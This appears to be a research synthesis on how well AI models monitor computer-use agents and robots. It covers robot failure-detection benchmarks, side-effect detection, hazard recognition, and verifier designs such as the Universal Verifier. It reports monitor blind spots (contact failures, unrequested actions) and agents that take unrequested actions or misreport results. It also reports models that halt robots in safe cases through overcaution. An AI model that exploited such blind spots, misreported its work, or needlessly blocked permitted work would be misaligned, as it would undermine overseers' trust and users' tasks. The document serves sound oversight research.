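A builder can also withhold the agent's reasoning and closing message but keep the action log. In the tests above, removing the reasoning lowered the score by 0 to 1.8 points, much less than removing everything did. But if a task asks for information, the monitor has to see the agent's final answer to judge it.

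The remaining option is to give the monitor only the task and the frames at first, have it write down what the frames show, and then have it compare that description with the agent's account. Molmo2's drop from 83% to 56% is the best argument for this order, since after someone made a claim, the model reported less than it could recognize.

Cao and colleagues built a stricter form of this for questions about order. In their reversal test, they ask the model which action came first, without showing it the claim, and then ask again with the frames reversed. Suppose the model gives "A first" a probability of 0.9 with the frames in order and 0.2 with them reversed. The difference of 0.7 suggests that the answer depends on the frames. If the second probability is 0.85, the model probably favors "A first" regardless of the frames. When the average difference over several samples is below 0.3, the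 software tries more frames and, if that doesn't help, gives no answer.

For the five models in the table, the test gave an answer on between 47% and 85% of the videos, and 92% to 100% of those answers were right. For the four models that couldn't read the order, it gave no answer at least 87% of the time. But the test works only for questions whose answer changes when the footage runs backwards, so it can't be used for "Did the agent save the file?"

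For other questions, the monitor can still read the frames before it sees the agent's text. This requires a second call to the model, and the first reading may miss details that the text would have helped it notice. Rosset and colleagues' verifier already scores runs in two passes, so the extra call is not a major obstacle. The bigger danger is that the monitor revises a correct first reading after seeing the agent's confident account. The first reading should therefore stay on record, and any disagreement with the agent's account should prompt a check. If the frames show an unsaved-changes mark in the title bar and the agent writes that it saved the file, someone should open the file.

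## How accurate are its verdicts on robot camera footage?

Checking whether a robot pushed a plug all the way into its socket is harder than opening a file to check that a computer-use agent saved it. A monitor usually has to judge the robot from the instruction and the camera footage alone. *FailBench*, from September 2026, is the broadest test of such verdicts. The best of the thirteen models it tested, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, or about one wrong verdict in four on an even mix of successes and failures.

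The average combines very different results. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.90 on one collection of footage and 0.60 on another, where guessing would score 0.50.

### Fourteen collections of footage

Researchers often test a failure detector on footage from a single lab, with one robot and one way of producing failures. Many of those failures are artificial, made for example by altering a successful run or pairing it with an instruction it doesn't fulfil. A model can then score well by detecting traces of how the failures were made, and may do much worse on failures that occur naturally.

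Navasardyan and colleagues screened about 30 public collections and used fourteen, twelve from real robots and two from simulators. The final set has 1,176 failures and 1,021 successes. In three quarters of the failures, a control program or a human operator tried the task and failed. In most of the others, someone staged the mistake or constructed it afterwards from a recording.

Natural failures seem harder to detect than staged or constructed ones. In the published scores, Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 0.74 on the eight collections with natural failures and 0.80 on the four collections with staged or constructed failures that can be scored this way. Gemma-4-31B-it, the runner-up, averaged 0.72 and 0.81. The collections also differ in their robots, cameras and tasks, so the origin of the failures may not fully explain the gap.

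The table shows seven of the collections.

| Footage | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B-it | Mean of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop tasks with mistakes an operator made on purpose | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Moving items from bin to bin | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Picking, placing and pushing, in before-and-after images | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Various tasks at labs that share one type of robot | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
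| Stacking, inserting and folding with low-cost arms | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| A wide range of tasks that people did by remote control | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Assembling parts on a task board by remote control | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.89 on the bins partly because of how the robot failed there. In 61 of the 67 failures, the robot ran out of time, which is probably easy to see. The collection also has only 13 successes, so one wrong verdict on a success changes the score by almost 0.04.

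None of the thirteen models scored above 0.60 on the assembly footage, though Gemma-4-31B-it reached 0.61 in a rerun with different settings. With only 124 clips, the margin of error is about 0.09 either way, so the exact top score is uncertain, but all the models were closer to guessing than to being reliable.

The labels come from the people who collected the footage. Navasardyan and colleagues checked about a quarter of the clips by hand and replaced any with a wrong or ambiguous label. The unchecked clips probably include some wrong labels, so even a perfect monitor might not score 1.0. All the footage shows arms with two-jaw grippers on tabletops, and only 98 attempts use two arms. The scores may not hold for humanoids, robots that move around, or hands with several fingers.

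### Newer models

*FailBench* includes no models from the Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 families. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tested four recent models on footage from two of the same collections. Each model saw only four frames per attempt, all from one camera. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Model | Low-cost SO-101 arms (268 attempts) | Eight other robot set-ups (459 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
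| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

Scores on the SO-101 collection were much higher, but the two tests used different clips. With footage from three cameras, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 and Gemma-4-31B-it scored 0.78. Navasardyan and colleagues used only attempts by the most successful of seven control programs, while Chen's test covered all seven. The weaker programs may have failed in more obvious ways.

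On the other set-ups, the newer models did no better than Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 0.83 on the part of that collection it was tested on. This comparison is also loose, because Navasardyan and colleagues had removed clips of partial progress and checked the rest by hand, which probably made their version easier. Four frames are also a handicap, though perhaps a small one, since the score of an open model, JEV-27B-VL, rose only from 77.4% to 79.4% on these set-ups when Chen gave it ten frames and a slightly different prompt.

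Neither test includes Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2. According to Hansen and Xu, the model now judges success from raw video instead of still images so that it can detect problems that occur partway through an attempt.

In Chen's paper, one person also watched 200 clips that robot hobbyists and researchers had shared online, each from a different dataset, and couldn't tell in 65 of them whether the robot had succeeded. The four models were right 93% to 94% of the time on the 135 clear clips. That figure doesn't apply to the unclear clips, on which a monitor that must answer yes or no will still give a verdict.

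### Why contact is harder to see than motion

Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that the models' verdicts are accurate when the outcome depends on which object moved, but close to chance when it depends on physical contact. In the errors they examined, the models mostly detected when a robot took the wrong object or one of the wrong colour, but mostly missed grippers that closed on nothing, grips that slipped, and objects released in the wrong place.

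Part of the reason is that some failures are very small in the image. If a camera's picture is 640 pixels wide and covers a metre of table, each pixel spans about 1.6 millimetres. A plug that stops three millimetres short of its socket then differs from a fully inserted one by about two pixels, whereas an apple in the wrong bowl changes thousands of pixels.

Another reason is that a picture has no depth, so two objects on the same line of sight appear in the same place whether they touch or not. This probably misled Gemma-4-31B-it in the case of the grapes, where the robot's jaws never closed. Extra cameras help only if the model checks one view against another, which it didn't do there.

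The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Navasardyan and colleagues didn't label the clips by the kind of evidence each one requires, so they couldn't score the models separately on motion and contact. They base the distinction on their impression of the clips they examined. They also suggest that the models may have scored low on assembly because they lack knowledge of that particular task board.

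A simulator allows a cleaner test because researchers can film exactly the same outcome from several angles. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated arm hold a four-centimetre cube still over a tray without letting go, which counts as a failure. The bottom of the cube was above the tray's rim in half of the cases, and below the rim but at least a centimetre above the floor in the other half. The researchers showed the final picture to Qwen3.8-27B and asked whether the robot had put the cube into the tray.

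| Camera | Accepted with the cube above the rim | Accepted with the cube below the rim |
|---|---|---|
| Low, in front | 0 of 160 | 148 of 160 |
| Oblique, from above | 85 of 160 | 160 of 160 |
| Level, from the side | 0 of 160 | 16 of 160 |
| Straight down | 0 of 160 | 0 of 160 |

In footage from the front, the model made no errors with the cube at its original height, but it was wrong almost every time when the cube was a few centimetres lower. From the side, it rejected most of the same cubes. The robot's hand often covers the cube in footage from above, so the model's perfect score in that view is less impressive than it looks.

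The question was also a little unfair, because the instruction was "Put the red cube into the tray" and the prompt didn't mention that the robot had to let go. A person who saw the cube well inside the tray might also have called it a success. A monitor's prompt should therefore state any conditions for success that the instruction leaves out, such as an open gripper.

### Doubts that end in "success"

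Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of the reasoning that Gemma-4-31B-it wrote before its wrong verdicts. The model often identified what was uncertain and then called the attempt a success anyway. It wrote "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" about a toy at the mouth of a drawer, but never answered the question. Its reasoning about a failed stacking attempt ended with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No."

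The model tended to mark a task as finished when the robot had only approached it well. In one clip, a robot carried a bolt to its hole and turned it halfway, and the model counted the bolt as inserted. It also accepted attempts that could not have worked, including one where the bowl was upside down for the whole recording.

The dropped apple case is a more serious error because the frames clearly showed an empty bowl. The model made its false statement while it was supposedly checking its own answer. In a monitor's log, the extra text from such a check can be mistaken for a second observation.

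This inspection was informal and looked mostly at one model. The paper does not report failure and success recall separately for the strongest models across the collections, so the claim that they lean toward reporting success rests largely on this inspection. One collection has 30 failures and no successes. Gemini 3 Flash caught 12 of the failures in the main test and 17 in a later run with different settings, while Gemma-4-31B-it caught 22 and then 19. These numbers fit the claim, but they also show how much verdicts on a small set can change between runs.

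Gemma-4-31B-it wrote an average of 1,868 characters of reasoning before a wrong answer and 1,464 before a right one, so its mistakes weren't simply the result of shorter reasoning. Harder clips probably lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so this doesn't show that more reasoning is useless.

Guan and colleagues found something similar in newer models. They asked each judge whether the gripper was holding the cube, along with three other questions about the scene, and measured how well the answers predicted its verdict. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were less likely to give a "success" verdict when they answered that the gripper was holding the cube. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, that answer made almost no difference. These two models may have recognized the grip and decided that the instruction allowed it. They also ran with little reasoning, so they might weigh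 the evidence better at a higher setting.

### Better robots leave harder failures

On computer use, a monitor's accuracy depended heavily on how many failures looked like successes, so better agents might be harder to monitor. Guan and colleagues tested this with the cube and the tray. They improved a simple control program over several rounds by keeping only attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes. Qwen3.8-27B judged every attempt from the low front camera but did not influence the training.

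| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that ended with the cube still held in the air | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of those failures that the monitor accepted | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Wrongly accepted failures of this kind, out of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

After the training, the monitor made fewer mistakes in total because there were fewer failures to miss, but it missed half of the failures of this kind instead of a third. Training had removed most of the cases where the cube hung high above the tray, and in a larger share of the remaining failures the cube was below the rim. The monitor therefore became more useful for estimating the robot's success rate but less useful for finding the remaining failures.

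More than half of the increase came from the updating method itself, rather than from the robot getting better. When the researchers updated the program in the same way but kept every attempt, including the failures, the monitor accepted 41.4% of the held cubes. The result also comes from one simulated task, one camera and 175 remaining failures, and a modern robot's neural network might not fail in this way, so it is best read as proof that the effect can occur.

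The practical lesson is to test a monitor again on recent failures whenever the robot improves.

### Do purpose-built detectors do better?

Five of the models in *FailBench* are specialists, which researchers made by training general models further on robot failures. All five scored below the general models they started from. The table gives the average balanced accuracy.

| Specialist | Starting model | Specialist's score | Starting model's score |
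|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | InternVL3-8B | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | PaliGemma2-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Two of the differences are tiny. The small difference for FailSense means little because both versions were practically guessing. ViFailback, like RoboFAC, answered "failure" to almost everything.

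Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Guardian*, arguing that failure detectors are weak because they were trained on too few failures. Most robot datasets contain successful demonstrations, and letting a robot fail thousands of times is slow and can be dangerous, so the team generated failures automatically.

The full dataset has more than 36,000 examples. Some are successful movements in a simulator, changed so that the gripper stays open, misses the object, takes the wrong object or puts the right one in the wrong place. Others use recordings of real robots. Some of these pair the unaltered pictures with a changed instruction, and others replace the final picture with the first one so that nothing seems to have happened. The dataset also includes generated plans with faults, such as a missing step.

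On three sets of real footage that it hadn't trained on, Guardian was 10 to 13 percentage points more accurate than its starting model. These figures average its accuracy on plans and on completed steps where a set has both. On one of the sets, training on simulated failures alone lowered accuracy from 75% to 66%, while training on simulated and real examples together raised it to 85%.

The two papers agree on the footage that Pacaud and colleagues published, which makes up two of the thirteen collections in *FailBench*. Guardian clearly beat its starting model on both, scoring 0.74 against 0.58 on one and 0.85 against 0.56 on the other. On the remaining eleven collections it did worse than the starting model, scoring 0.60 against 0.64.

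One explanation is that Guardian learned what failures look like in its builders' own data and little that carries over to other footage. The format of the test may also matter. Guardian learned to judge one step of a task from pictures taken before and after it. In *FailBench*, only the two collections from Guardian's builders come as before-and-after pictures. The others provide video of an attempt, so *FailBench* can't separate the effect of unfamiliar footage from that of an unfamiliar format. Pacaud and colleagues report 86% accuracy on single steps from a dataset called RoboFail. When Navasardyan and colleagues gave Guardian 30 complete episodes from the same dataset, all of them failures, it caught nine.

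Guardian was helpful when used as its builders intended. Pacaud and colleagues had it check the plan and each step of a real robot arm's work, and let the robot try again up to three times when Guardian reported a failure. They ran three tasks 20 times each under normal conditions and 20 times while a person interfered, for example by moving an object.

| Monitor | Successes, normal conditions | Successes, with interference |
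|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| InternVL3-8B without extra training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The untrained monitor made the robot perform worse under normal conditions, presumably because its wrong verdicts disrupted attempts that were going well. It still helped when a person interfered, because so many attempts were already failing. Even Guardian still made mistakes about contact. In one example, it judged a grasp successful when the robot had failed to pick up the plate.

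Other specialized models also lose much of their advantage on footage unlike their training data. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on simulated runs paired with the wrong instructions. The model was right about 90% of the time on new examples of the same kind. On real footage from two cameras, it scored 62%, rising to 74% after its final part was retrained on similar real footage. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model with no such training, scored 75%. The small model also caught 89% of failures in a second simulator, but that test contained no successes, so answering "failure" every time would have scored 100%.

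Chen made the fairest comparison, showing the same pictures to a specialist model and to the model it was trained from. Training on about 52,600 attempts raised balanced accuracy from 88.1% to 95.2% on the SO-101 arms, which were well represented in the training data. On the eight other set-ups, balanced accuracy fell from 79.4% to 78.2%, a difference too small to mean much.

A team can therefore expect to gain from training a monitor on labelled failures from its own robot. Without that data, it has little reason to choose a published specialist model over a strong general one.

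### Reading the control program's internal signals

Other detectors use signals from inside the program that controls the robot instead of judging the finished video. They are meant to raise an alarm before the attempt is over. Many of them work with vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce the robot's movements.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two such signals. One is the Mahalanobis distance between the control model's current internal state and its states on the data from its final round of training. This distance measures how far the current state is from the average of those states, relative to how much they normally vary. A large distance means the model is in a situation unlike those it learned from.

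The other signal is how consistent the model's plans are. The model predicts a series of movements, carries out the first few, and then predicts again. If it predicts 16 movements and carries out eight, the last eight of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. Strong disagreement between the two means the model's plans are unstable. *VLA-FAIL* needs no examples of failure for either signal.

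A detector of this kind usually produces a failure score s at each moment t and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) defines the detection time as

t_det = min { t : s_t ≥ h }

The monitor raises an alarm when its score first reaches a threshold. A low threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. According to Navasardyan and colleagues, most builders set the threshold using only successful runs, with a method called conformal prediction. Put simply, they choose a threshold that only a small share of successful runs, such as 5%, would cross.

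These detectors can warn early and don't need a clear camera view of the gripper. But each one works only with the control model it was built for, and detectors that read internal states become less accurate with new lighting, clutter, unfamiliar objects or reworded instructions. The detectors also measure trouble in the control model, not whether the robot completed the task. If the control model shows no uncertainty when the robot lets go of a part slightly too early, the detector might not raise an alarm. Sentinel, a detector from 2024, combines the two approaches. It checks whether the planned movements are consistent to catch erratic behaviour, and uses a VLM to check the footage for a robot that moves smoothly but makes no progress.

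### What force and touch could add

Contact is harder to detect by sight than by touch. Cameras can show how well a part is aligned and how far it has gone in, but they can't directly measure the force between the parts (*Contact Harness*, 2026).

On camera, a plug that stops short may look just like one that is fully inserted, but the force readings differ. In an example from *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (2026), the force is zero as the plug approaches, rises when it touches the socket, drops to almost zero as it slides in, and jumps when it reaches the end. If the robot stops too early, that final jump is missing. If the plug is misaligned, the force builds up against the rim and stays high.

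A single force reading isn't enough, though. *CoTacWAM* (2026) points out that a plug meets strong resistance both when it settles into place and when it hits the panel around the socket. Its detector therefore uses the history of forces and movements, and reports a failure only if the score stays high for a while. *Contact Harness* adds that a force sensor at the wrist registers that the robot is pressing against something but can't always identify what it is touching or where, so a camera is still useful for that.

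Sound might also help, for instance when a connector clicks into place. Four of the collections in *FailBench* recorded force or sound, but Navasardyan and colleagues gave the models only the pictures and the instruction. The 0.60 on assembly therefore measures only what these models could judge from video, and the force and sound recordings may already contain the evidence they lacked.

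## Does it notice harmful or unrequested actions?

A robot can crack the panel around a socket while pushing a plug fully into it. A verdict of "succeeded" would be correct about the task but omit the damage. Most accuracy figures for verdicts come from tests of whether an agent did what it was told, so a monitor that scores well on them may still be poor at noticing what else the agent did.

### Why success and harm need separate questions

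A monitor can judge success from the instruction. If a user asks an agent to buy a certain kettle, the monitor can check that the agent ordered that kettle in the right quantity and that the payment went through. An agent that also bought a warranty would pass all of these checks. The monitor's builder could add a check for extra items, but that would miss an agent that signed the user up for a newsletter or replaced the saved delivery address, and nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone.

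Signs of success usually appear near the end of a run, while the warranty offer may appear on a single screenshot in the middle. The monitor also has to judge which unrequested actions the user would mind, since few people would object if an agent closed a cookie banner without being told to.

Rosset and colleagues therefore gave their judge, the Universal Verifier, a separate pass for side effects. The verifier writes a checklist from the task alone and scores the run against it. It then looks for actions with real consequences that the user didn't request and the checklist doesn't already penalize. In one run, the user wanted to compare shipping costs and delivery times for a coolant sensor at two shops. The agent added the sensor to the cart, which the checklist didn't cover.

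A side effect like this almost always turns the final verdict into a failure, but it only partly lowers the separate score for how well the agent worked, depending on how serious it is. Seriousness is hard to judge in the cart example because some shops show the shipping cost only in the cart, so a user might excuse that click but not a purchase. The paper's main results measure agreement on the whole verdict, so they don't show how many side effects this pass catches or how often it raises a false alarm.

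### Judges on the web: many alarms, few of them right

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) scored judges on side effects separately. Experts reviewed 1,302 runs by web agents and recorded whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects. The judges answered the same question using only the last screenshot and the agent's text.

The published percentages imply that 72 of the 1,106 test runs had a side effect. The third column of the table is worked out from that number.

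| Judge | Side effects caught | Harmless runs flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 78% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 58% | 42% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44% | 19% | 14.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32% | 31% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o reached 90% by flagging about 870 of the 1,106 runs, so a person checking its flags would still have to review nearly four runs in five. GPT-4o mini flagged harmless runs about as often as runs with a side effect, so its flags were almost useless. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best at telling the two apart, but it missed more than half of the side effects.

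The same judges were much better at detecting when an agent was stuck in a loop. GPT-4o caught 96% of loops, and 79% of those it flagged were real. Loops were far more common than side effects, and they are easy to recognize in a list of actions.

The wording of the question may explain some of the false alarms. Web agents take many unnecessary steps, and almost any step "could" have a side effect. A narrower question, such as whether the agent bought, sent, changed or deleted anything without being asked, might work better, but Lù and colleagues didn't test one. They report agreement between experts only for the success label, so it isn't clear how consistently people would apply the side-effect label.

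Seeing the last screenshot did little to help GPT-4o mini, whose flags were right about 7% of the time whether it saw that screenshot, a text version of the final page, both or neither. This makes sense if the final page seldom shows the side effect. All of these judges are old as of December 2026, so the results are better evidence that side effects are hard to detect than of how well a current model would do.

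### When someone names the harm in advance

Judges may do much better when told which harm to look for. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for computer-use agents, each case has its own written safety criterion. Two people labelled 216 runs as safe or unsafe and agreed on 210. The automatic judge gave the same label on 202 of those 210, or 96%.

The two tests differ in method as well as in the question. The people in *LPS-Bench* worked from text logs rather than footage, and the comparison leaves out the six runs they disagreed on. The result is good evidence that a model can check a run against a stated safety rule, but it doesn't show that a model would notice a harm that no stated rule covers, or notice harm in video footage.

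*AgentHorizon* (2026) contains 166 hours of screen recordings of people doing tasks on Windows, Linux and macOS, with a median length of 121 steps. One of its labels for failed runs, "Bad Side Effect", covers runs that reach the intended goal but cause harm, risk or unwanted consequences. In one example, a judge accepted a run that completed the task but also published something without being asked.

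*AgentHorizon* counts a run with unrequested actions as a failure, whereas Lù and colleagues label side effects separately from success. A monitor's failure recall therefore reflects how well it notices unrequested actions only if the test's labellers counted them as failures. Testing a monitor on agents that aren't trying to avoid notice also doesn't establish how accurate it would be on agents that are.

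### Can models see physical danger?

With robots, an unrequested consequence can be an injury. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) uses ASIMOV-2.0, a set of safety tests from Google DeepMind, to test whether AI can perceive such dangers. AI models turned reports of real injuries from American emergency departments into written scenarios and realistic videos of five to ten seconds. Of the 287 clips in the video test, 94 show someone facing a realistic risk of injury and 193 are harmless but potentially confusing.

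In the written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely type of injury from four options 92% of the time on average. On video, GPT-5's accuracy was 40 percentage points lower and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had a smaller gap. One written scenario describes a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. A model that reads this only has to know that pills can poison children, but in a video it would also have to notice the pill. The written and filmed scenarios are different, though, so some of the gap may be due to differences in difficulty.

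The researchers also asked for the last moment a robot could have prevented the injury. Five people marked this moment in each video, and the researchers kept only the videos where their answers were close. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by less than 0.75 seconds on average and came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos.

That is fairly precise, but it doesn't show that the model could raise an alarm in time. A model that gets the whole clip can work backwards from the accident, which a live monitor can't do. The 56% also includes answers up to half a second late, when the human raters estimated that a robot could no longer prevent the injury.

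### Newer models miss less but stop too often

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on a task closer to a live decision. The model sees two to eight frames of a robot at work, up to the present moment, and must choose what the robot should do next: go ahead, refuse, ask a question, continue with safeguards, recover from a mistake by itself or call a person. The model must also explain the hazard. The table gives results for the 540 tasks with several frames.

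| Model | Right response | Right response and hazard | Went ahead when it shouldn't have | Held back when it was safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.4% | 67.0% | 3.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 65.6% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.0% | 58.1% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.9% | 44.1% | 10.2% | 52.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 rarely let the robot carry on when it should have refused, asked, taken precautions or called for help. But it also held the robot back in 42% of the cases where carrying on was safe. The percentages in the last column imply only 57 such cases, so Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by just nine. Even so, all four models were clearly overcautious. Most of what a working robot does is safe, so a monitor this cautious would often interrupt it unnecessarily.

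Choosing among six responses is harder than raising an alarm, and people don't always agree on the answer. When three other experts labelled a sample of these tasks without seeing the reference answers, their majority vote matched the reference 91.7% of the time, about 19 percentage points above the best models in the table.

Cui and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on about 40,000 examples. Before training, it went ahead in 23.2% of the cases where it shouldn't have. After training, it never did, but it held back in 71.9% of safe cases, up from 47.4%.

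These videos are also AI-generated, and the researchers threw out frames in which a key object was blurred or hidden, which are common in footage from a real robot's camera. The models were choosing a robot's next action, not reporting on another agent, so the scores measure how well they recognize hazards but not how fully they would report them.

### What police footage adds

Missing an action in real police body camera footage can have serious consequences. In September 2026, Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* reported that in about one case in four, models got basic details wrong, such as whether an officer handcuffed someone or drew a gun. The underlying study, *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026), collected 185 hours of public footage from departments in three states and the District of Columbia. Thirty-three students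 labelled clips of one second, ten seconds and one minute for actions such as running, handcuffing, drawing a weapon and giving medical aid.

The "one in four" figure describes the best of twelve models, which were right about 77% of the time on one-minute clips, while the worst were right 11% of the time. The figure covers all the actions together, so it doesn't mean the models missed one gun in four. Drawn weapons seem to be among the harder cases, since even Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled with them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other models named in the news report, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are well behind those of December 2026. The study also didn't test the specialized products that police departments already use.

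*From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026), a smaller British study, used newer models and had them list events rather than answer set questions. It gave four systems 27 published recordings with sound, totalling 118 minutes. The systems had to find 16 types of event, such as handcuffing or Taser use, and give the time of each. GPT-5 then sorted the reported events into the 16 types.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14.2% of the reported events had no adequate support in the footage. Another model judged which events lacked support, and it agreed with people on 96 of the 100 events they checked. Gemini's F1 score, which is high only if a system finds most of the real events and reports few others, was 60.6 out of 100. An event counted only if its type was right and its time roughly matched, so some of the lost points come from bad timing or from how GPT-5 sorted the events. The score was 64.8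 on recordings under two minutes and 52.1 on those over five.

The error rates themselves don't carry over to footage of agents. An officer's camera shakes, often films in the dark and gets blocked when people struggle, while a screen recording is sharp and a robot's camera often stands still. A monitor may also have a log of the agent's commands, and police officers have no such log. But screen recordings often lack sound, which the British systems could use.

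The kinds of mistakes are more likely to carry over to monitoring agents. In both settings, the important action can be brief and surrounded by long stretches of routine, and a report can include events that the footage doesn't support. The police tests are easier in one respect, because the researchers told the models which actions to look for. A monitor looking for unrequested actions has no such list, and the results from *AgentRewardBench* suggest that this makes the job much harder.

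## What makes its reports more reliable?

A monitor can list most of what a successful run must contain, because the user's instruction implies it, but it has no complete list of unrequested actions to look for. Researchers have also tried showing the monitor the footage in more detail, giving it more time to reason, adding other judges, training it further, and giving it access to the computer after the run.

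The table shows one measured gain for each remedy. The tests and models differ, so the gains aren't directly comparable. Kappa measures agreement with people's labels beyond what would be expected by chance.

| Remedy | Tested on | Without | With | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A checklist scored against the screenshots | 140 web runs, Rosset and colleagues | kappa 0.43 | kappa 0.64 | About 65 model calls per run |
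| Cropping to the decisive region | *FailBench* | 0.773 balanced accuracy | 0.797 | One extra call |
| Letting the model choose what to watch | A long-video test | 87.5% | 88.5% | 88% fewer tokens |
| More reasoning (GPT-5.5) | *OSReward* | 89.0% | 90.4% | Longer reasoning |
| A vote of three models | *FailBench* | 0.76 balanced accuracy | 0.78 | About three times as much |
| Training a small judge | *OSReward* | 76.7% | 86.1% | About 100,000 training examples |
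| Inspecting the computer after the run | 414 desktop runs, *VeriCUA* | 74.1% | 82.0% | A second agent and a live computer |

### Writing the criteria before seeing the run

Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research published the Universal Verifier in April 2026. It judges web agents in several steps:

1. A model reads only the user's task and writes a checklist of criteria, each worth some number of points.
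2. It scores the checklist from the agent's action history, without any images.
3. It rates how relevant every screenshot is to every criterion, and keeps the few best screenshots for each one.
4. It writes down what those screenshots show about each criterion.
5. It scores the checklist again with this evidence. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's claim, the screenshot counts.
6. It looks for side effects, decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and lists what went wrong.

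In an early version, the model wrote and scored the checklist in a single call. It tended to write criteria that the agent had already met, so the researchers separated the two steps.

Checklists can also be too demanding. One task was to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite and look up songs by the performers on Spotify. An older checklist also gave points for ticket prices, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had requested. The agent got 5 of 9 points, or 0.56, and failed. Without those three criteria, the same run got 5 of 6, or 0.83, above the pass mark of 0.8.

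The verifier also avoids penalizing one mistake twice. In another run, the agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest last name and report his net worth. It picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for the name but not for looking up the net worth of the man it had picked. The final verdict was still a failure, because the user got the wrong answer.

Matching screenshots to criteria matters most in long runs. For example, an agent might be asked to find the face wash that a men's magazine recommends and buy it on Amazon. The early screenshots show the recommendation, and the last ones show the purchase. A judge that sees only the end of the run can't check the recommendation, while one that gets every screenshot at once has to find the few that matter.

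Scoring with and without images is meant to expose claims that the agent made up. A model that can see the screenshots may supply support for a claim when the agent had none. If the two scores differ, the verifier looks more closely. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved by 6.2% on a standard measure, but the page the agent had opened gave 2.8%. A person could easily overlook that difference.

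A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed about 65 model calls, but the verifier can make most of them at the same time and can use a smaller model to rate the screenshots.

### Fewer accepted failures, many rejected successes

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two older judges. The WebVoyager judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge picks out the key points of the task, selects the most relevant screenshots, and reads the action history. The researchers ran each older judge with its original model and again with GPT-5.2, which the Universal Verifier uses. The agent runs they judged came from Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent.

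| Judge | Microsoft's 140 runs: kappa | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Outside firm's 106 runs: kappa | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
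| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The newer model mostly made the older judges stricter. They accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes, and WebJudge's kappa on Microsoft's runs fell. The Universal Verifier accepted fewer failures than either of them without rejecting more successes on Microsoft's runs.

Both kappas for the Universal Verifier are probably somewhat inflated. The developers used the 140 runs to measure their progress as they refined the design over 32 experiments. For the other 106 runs, people gave the labels after seeing the verifier's reasoning, and its kappa with the labels they gave beforehand was only 0.39. The published rates also imply that only about 17 of those 106 runs succeeded, so the 31% is based on five or six successful runs that the verifier rejected.

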